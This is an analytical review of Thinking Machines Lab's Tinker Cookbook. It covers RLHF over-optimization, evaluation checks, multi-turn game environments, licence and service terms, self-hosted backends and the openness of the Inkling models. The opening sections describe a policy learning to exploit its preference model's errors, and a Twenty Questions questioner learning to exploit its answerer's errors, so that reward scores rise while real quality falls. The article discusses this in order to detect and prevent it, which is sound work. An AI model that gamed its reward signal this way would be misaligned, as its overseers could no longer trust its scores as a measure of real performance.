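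This problem is called over-optimization. A preference model learns from a limited set of answers and can pick up shortcuts, such as favoring a confident tone because people often chose confident answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce whatever scores highest, which includes both better answers and answers that the preference model overrates. As the policy's answers become less like those in the comparisons, the scores become less reliable, and more of each gain is likely to come from the preference model's mistakes. Eventually the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

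The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces part of the problem to developers training preference models to classify pairs correctly, which is different from guiding a policy toward good answers. The lecture calls accuracy on preference benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", so even a better test loss wouldn't show that a preference model guides a policy better.

*Teaching an LLM to Explore* (2026) describes a related failure in a small project that used Tinker. A model learned to choose which parts of a document to read before answering a question. Of three training runs, the one with the lowest training reward produced the best model, whose answers had an F1 score of 0.172 out of 1. The rewards were hand-written rather than learned, and three runs are not much evidence.

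Two features of the tutorial's setup make over-optimization more likely. The policy and the preference model come from the same base model, so they may share blind spots. The third-stage configuration also sets no penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Unless the library's defaults add one, only the low learning rate and the early stop at 40 steps limit that drift.

Some of the improvement is probably real. The HHH comparisons date from 2022, and a recent 9-billion-parameter model may well write better answers than those in the dataset. The jump from 45% to 70% is also easier to believe than the rise to 98%, because the policy has had less time to exploit the preference model's weaknesses. But the lab presents the later rise as further learning, and the tutorial's only evidence for this is the preference model's own scores.

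The tutorial prints one answer from before training and one from after. When asked what matters most in learning a new programming language, the base model gives a reasonable answer, then invents a follow-up question from the user and starts to answer it. The trained model gives two sentences about purpose and context and stops. That is a better chat reply, but SFT alone could have taught the model to stop. The tutorial doesn't compare the SFT model with the final one, which would help show what the training after SFT added.

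### An independent check

The best check would be to have people compare answers from the SFT model and the trained model without knowing which is which. A few hundred prompts would be enough to detect a large improvement. With 256 comparisons, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a true win rate of 70% would be easy to distinguish from 50%.

A cheaper option is a second judge that played no part in training, preferably from a different model family. The Cookbook supports this through Inspect AI, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute. Users need to name the judge explicitly; otherwise, according to a comment in the lab's example code, the grader defaults to the model under evaluation. The lab's older DPO guide also shows how to run IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions a program can check, such as writing a required number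 of words. IFEval doesn't measure whether people like an answer, but a falling score would suggest that training had damaged other abilities.

These tests are best run at several points in training, with the results plotted against the preference model's win rate. The preference model is still a useful guide if the two rise together, but if the independent score levels off while the win rate keeps climbing, the user should go back to an earlier checkpoint. The tutorial saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which would miss the steep part of the curve between steps 40 and 60, so a longer run needs a shorter interval.

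### Three games with other players

The tournament compares answers that are each written in a single turn. The Cookbook also trains models on tasks where they take several turns and another player responds. Thinking Machines Lab's *Multiturn Training* presents three games in order of difficulty, and the difficulty comes mainly from the other player.

| Game | Other player | Who learns |
|---|---|---|
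| Guess the number | A few lines of Python | The guesser |
| Twenty Questions | A fixed language model | The questioner |
| Tic-tac-toe | The same model | Both sides |

In all three, the training loop adds up each player's rewards over the whole game and compares the totals within the group. Training therefore penalizes even an excellent question if the model loses the game, and it takes many games for such errors to average out.

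In Guess the Number, the model guesses a hidden number, and a script replies that the guess is too high or too low. The replies are always correct and take almost no compute to produce, so this is the best game for debugging a new environment. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range with each guess, which finds any number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses, so a user can compare the trained model with perfect play.

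In **Twenty Questions**, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden word. A second language model answers them, because a few lines of Python can't handle questions like "Is it something you'd find in a kitchen?" In *RL Environments*, an older guide from Thinking Machines Lab, both players start as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but training changes only the questioner's weights.

A fixed answerer keeps the task stable, which makes progress easier to measure. But the answerer, an 8-billion-parameter model, will sometimes answer wrongly, and the questioner can learn to work around its particular errors. A questioner that wins more often may have become better at the game, or only better at playing with this answerer. Testing it with a different answerer would help distinguish the two, and requires changing only the model used in the evaluation.

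In tic-tac-toe, the model plays against itself, so its opponent changes whenever it does. The lab considers this the hardest of the three because it involves training more than one player at once. Each `Env` serves one player, so the group builder creates two together for each game, and they share a board.

In self-play, the opponent is always at the right level, but the model has less to learn from as it improves. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the group is a single game. After a win, the two players' advantages are +1 and −1. After a draw, both are 0 and the model learns nothing. Two perfect players always draw, so a model that masters the game stops getting any signal from it. The side that moves first is also more likely to win, so some of its reward comes from moving first rather than from playing well.

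The lab describes both tic-tac-toe and RLHF as self-play, but tic-tac-toe has one big advantage. The rules determine who won, so the model can't win by impressing an unreliable judge. It could still learn habits that work only against itself, and, as in the tournament, the average result wouldn't reveal them.

The remedy is to test against an outside opponent. In *Train a reasoning model to play tic tac toe with PPO*, a tutorial for a separate training library called Unstable Baselines, a small Qwen model learns by playing copies of itself and is evaluated against a fixed opponent. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that the opponent could be a program that plays perfectly, and the useful measure would then be how often the model avoids losing. The Cookbook's README also lists "cross-play", in which the model faces a different model, as part of the multi-agent recipe.

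Thinking Machines Lab gives no scores, learning curves or training times in its overview of the games. It refers readers to each recipe's README for the expected performance. The lab introduces the games as examples of how to build multi-turn environments, and that is the safest way to treat them until users have run them and compared the results with an untrained model.

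## The licence, the hosted service and the lab's claim to openness

Anyone can read the Cookbook's code, including the game environments and the DPO loss, without a Tinker account. Running a recipe requires an account by default, because the training happens on Tinker, a closed and paid service. This dependence is the main objection to the lab's claim to practise open science.

### What the licence covers

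The Cookbook's code is under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to Jimmy Song's profile of the library. The licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the code, even inside a closed commercial product. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Contributors also license to users any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe, but users lose that patent licence if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the same code.

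A company could therefore copy the renderers into its own training system without asking or paying the lab. But the licence covers only the Cookbook, and a training run involves four other things.

| Part | Is it open? | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cookbook code | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Tinker SDK | Free to download | Tinker's terms, plus any licence in the package itself |
| Tinker's server software | No | The lab keeps all rights |
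| Base models | Mostly open weights | Each developer's own licence |
| The user's trained weights | Up to the user, in most cases | The base model's licence still applies |

The SDK is the least clear case. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) let customers use the APIs and other software that come with Tinker only with the service, and the lab can revoke this permission. An open-source licence in the package would give broader rights to the code, so anyone who wants to redistribute the SDK should check whether their version includes one.

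For base models from other developers, the customer has to follow the developer's licence, and the lab takes no responsibility for it. These licences vary. The Apache Software Foundation's *generative tooling terms reviewed*, a draft review of AI licences and terms, lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B under Apache 2.0 and several Kimi K2 models under a modified MIT licence, which requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Changing the model name in a Cookbook script can therefore change what the user may do with the result.

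Customers can make commercial use of the fine-tuned models they download. If they fine-tune one of the lab's own models, the lab keeps ownership of the base model and claims none over the changes. With LoRA, those changes are the small matrices *B* and *A*, which are useless without the original weights *W*. Anyone can download *W* for an open-weight Qwen model, but if the lab keeps the weights of one of its own models closed, customers own an adapter that they can run only on the lab's servers. The terms also exclude the lab's own models from the weights that customers may download, unless the lab agrees in writing.

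### What Tinker's terms restrict

The terms, which the lab last updated on January 10, 2026, ban a long list of uses. These are the ones most likely to matter to Cookbook users:

- developing products that compete with the lab's
- "benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service"
- reverse engineering any part of Tinker
- uploading health information, financial information or data about children under 13
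- passing off a model's output as human writing
- anything the lab considers harmful or objectionable, in its sole discretion.

The ban on competing products is vague, especially now that the lab sells access to its own models as well as a training service. A company that trains a model to sort its own support tickets is probably safe, but one that plans to sell a general-purpose chat model or its own fine-tuning service should ask first.

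The benchmarking ban applies to the service, so it presumably doesn't stop users from measuring the accuracy of a model they trained with a recipe. The lab encourages people to replicate research on Tinker. But a customer who published a comparison of Tinker's speed with a competitor's could be breaking the ban, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the lab's claims about its infrastructure.

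The ban on health and financial data seems inconsistent with the lab's interest in large corporate customers, but those customers can sign a separate enterprise agreement, which overrides the standard terms where the two conflict. For everyone else, the ban applies as written.

The lab may review customers' data and outputs, by hand or automatically, to check that they follow the rules. It promises not to use this content to develop or improve its technology, which is broader than the promise not to train on it.

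Either side can end the agreement at any time by written notice, and the lab can withdraw a model or feature without notice. After termination, the lab will make reasonable efforts to keep the customer's files available for 30 days, unless it ended the agreement because the customer broke the rules. Checkpoints have no expiry date by default, but customers can lose them when their account ends, so it is safer to download any weights they want to keep. Withdrawing a model also hinders replication, because nobody can then rerun recipes based on it on Tinker.

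### How well the lab's record supports its claim

Thinking Machines Lab says on its website that "science is better when shared" and that it plans to publish technical posts, papers and code often. It argues that a few top labs hold most of the knowledge about training frontier models, which limits both public debate and people's ability to use AI well. It also promises to share code, datasets and model specifications to help outside researchers work on alignment. In its README, the lab describes the Cookbook as "built in the spirit of open science and collaborative development".

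The Cookbook is good evidence that the lab is keeping its promise to publish code. It includes working implementations of methods that companies often keep private, along with many of the settings those methods need. The lab has also published the research behind some recipes, such as its work on LoRA and on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's scores of the student's own answers. People can learn from all of this without paying for Tinker.

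The lab has also given research and teaching grants for work on Tinker, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) sets out a newer program for safety research. Tinker's terms mention grants in the form of prepaid credits, which help researchers who can't afford the service but also increase the number who use it.

The lab names SDFT and forecasting as its two examples of recipes inspired by users. SDFT began as academic work done without Tinker. The forecasting customer is probably Mantic, a company that has used Tinker since the service launched. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for the lab by Mantic's Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison, describes how they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". The model earned more reward for giving a higher probability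 to what actually happened.

Mantic tested the model on a Metaculus forecasting tournament, using a scale on which answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models in the comparison. Answering 18.8% to every question, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The results come from a customer and appeared on the vendor's blog, but they show that a user's detailed work on Tinker reached the public.

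The claim that the Cookbook is a collaborative project is weaker for code contributions. The README's outdated instruction for contributors to wait until the private beta ends also appears on the package page for version 0.4.0, from May 2026. Yet the README also includes an invitation to contribute to the evaluation framework, and mentions automatic checks on all pull requests (proposed code changes). The instruction to wait may be an oversight, but it could still deter potential contributors. It is unclear how much outside code the lab has merged.

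If users email suggestions instead, Tinker's terms assign the lab all rights in feedback about its products, and the lab can use the ideas without credit or payment. It has still credited the users behind the best-known recipes it borrowed. But the lab mostly chooses ideas from its users and writes the code itself, which is less collaborative than most people would expect from the README.

The lab's documentation also falls short of the standards the lab sets for others. In its November 2025 call for community projects, Thinking Machines Lab asked researchers to compare new methods with simpler baselines, test several models and show raw outputs, and said it tries to follow the same guidelines. But the math recipes do not even report a score from before training.

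### Running the recipes without Tinker

The README's installation steps begin with signing up for Tinker and creating an API key. The lab has a commercial incentive to publish the Cookbook, which is free documentation for a paid product, because each useful recipe can bring in more customers. But users are less dependent on the service than this suggests.

Tinker's interface is small and its calls are public, so anyone can write a Tinker-compatible backend, meaning independent server software that answers the same calls. The Cookbook can then send its requests to that backend. When the lab invited community projects, it listed "a clean self-hosted implementation of the Tinker training API" among the contributions it wanted to feature.

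Moritz and Griggs (2025) had already released an early version, SkyRL tx, on October 6, 2025, five days after Tinker's launch. They described the open-source backend as experimental. It comes from SkyRL, a reinforcement learning project at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, in collaboration with the company Anyscale. A server receives the script's requests and queues them in a database. An engine then groups requests from different users, and a worker computes the gradients and updates the weights. Each engine runs one base model but can train many LoRA adapters on top of it.

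The first version to support reinforcement learning from start to finish followed on November 3. Moritz and Griggs gave instructions for running `rl_loop.py`, one of the Cookbook's minimal scripts, with Qwen3-4B on eight H100 GPUs. The user sets the API key to "dummy" and gives the script the local server's address, without changing its code. The example used a LoRA rank of 1, compared with Tinker's default of 32. Features still in progress included log probabilities for prompt tokens, LoRA on the model's embeddings, full-parameter training and more sampling options.

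By February 2026, Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) were saying that any training script written for Tinker could run on a user's own GPUs with "zero code changes". They want Tinker's API to become an open standard. They argue that code for a new training method usually runs only on its author's preferred framework, and that moving it to another takes days or weeks. A shared API would make methods easier to exchange, much as OpenAI's API made it easier to switch between providers of finished models. SkyRL has since merged the backend into its main library, which reached version 0.4.0 by October 2026.

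"Any training script" is a bigger claim than the `rl_loop.py` example can support. That script samples answers, scores them and updates one model. Other recipes need more from a backend:

| Recipe | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| DPO | A custom loss function and a reference model |
| RLHF | A policy and a preference model running together |
| Distillation from a larger model | A second base model, and the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote |
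| Image and audio recipes | A backend that accepts those inputs |

In the original SkyRL tx design, the RLHF tutorial could run on one engine because both of its models start from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Distillation from a larger teacher would need a second engine, and probably also the prompt log probabilities that were missing in November 2025. SkyRL may well handle all of this by now, but it makes sense to run a few steps of the exact recipe and model before renting hardware for a long run. A recipe that runs without errors still may not reach the scores the lab reports on Tinker.

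*OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes an open system for training many LoRA adapters on shared hardware. Despite its name, the system is not a Tinker-compatible backend. It shares Tinker's broad aim but has its own interface, with operations such as `train_step` and `generate`, and Zhu and You don't claim that it accepts Tinker's calls. In the current version, its workers send requests named `forward_backward_async` and `optim_step_async` to a training service. The Tinker SDK uses the same names, so OpenTinker looks more like a layer on top of a Tinker-style service than a replacement for one.

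SkyRL is a good answer to the objection that the recipes only work with the lab's product, at least for small open-weight models and simple recipes. Users can switch to it if Tinker raises its prices or closes. But they still have to pay for hardware, and eight H100s are expensive even to rent. The largest models on Tinker need far more hardware, so most people who want to train them will still depend on a hosted service.

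### How open the Inkling models are

The lab's own models are open in a different way from the Cookbook, which makes the training method public while the lab keeps its servers closed. When the lab released its model Inkling, it published the finished weights but very little about the training data.

Thinking Machines Lab says it trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The software developer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the model's data documentation, he wrote in *Inkling: Our open-weights model* (2026). The documentation mentions material from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, some of which "may be subject to intellectual property protection". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot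 AI's Kimi K2.5.

This is enough to fine-tune Inkling, but far from enough to reproduce it or to check whether its training data included a benchmark's questions. Researchers might also want the weights from before post-training, which a user requested on the model's Hugging Face discussion page within two days of the release. The Cookbook's RLHF tutorial starts from a model that hasn't been post-trained.

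Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which doesn't limit what people use the material for. But the lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads or uses the weights, including modified versions. It bans many harmful uses, such as weapons development and fraud, and also some that are often legal, such as fully automated decisions that affect people's rights in employment or insurance. The lab can change the policy at any time and treats continued use as acceptance.

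In *Apache-2.0 license clarification* (2026), a Hugging Face user named Araki objected that the policy makes the Apache label misleading. Araki asked the lab either to explain the extra terms, for example in a NOTICE file, or to stop using the Apache licence. A NOTICE file would warn people about the policy but couldn't make it part of the licence, because under Apache 2.0 such files don't change the licence's terms.

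Another user responded by publishing a copy of the weights, the *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, under Apache 2.0 with no use policy. The user notes that the original repository had neither a LICENSE nor a NOTICE file, and leaves open whether the lab's policy still binds people who also agreed to it.

The lab could argue that the licence gives permission under copyright law, while the policy is a separate contract with the people who download the weights. Google's Gemma 4 also combines Apache 2.0 with a linked use policy, and the Apache Software Foundation's draft similarly treats that policy as outside the licence. The draft adds that the policy in any case binds whoever runs the model, not the people who receive code written with it. The draft doesn't cover Inkling, and the foundation has not yet adopted it as guidance.

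The two documents could be legally compatible on this argument, but Araki is right that the label misleads, because someone who sees "Apache 2.0" would reasonably expect to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose. It is also unclear whether the policy binds everyone who downloads the weights. It makes an exception where the lab has "otherwise agreed in writing", and a user could argue that the Apache licence is such an agreement. Until the lab or a court settles this, companies that download Inkling from the lab should assume that the policy applies to them.

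The lab had not replied to Araki by July 17, two days after the release. In August, the lab's card for *Inkling-NVFP4*, a compressed version of the model, still showed both the Apache label and a link to the use policy.

**Later models.** The lab has also become more cautious about when it releases weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab points out that public weights can't be taken back and that capable models could help attackers. It now plans to widen access in stages, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" each time. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that would start with closed weights on Tinker, with an Apache 2.0 release planned for the following week, after outside safety tests. A short delay for testing is reasonable, but backends such as SkyRL can't run a model until its weights are public, so until then Cookbook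 users can only train it on Tinker.
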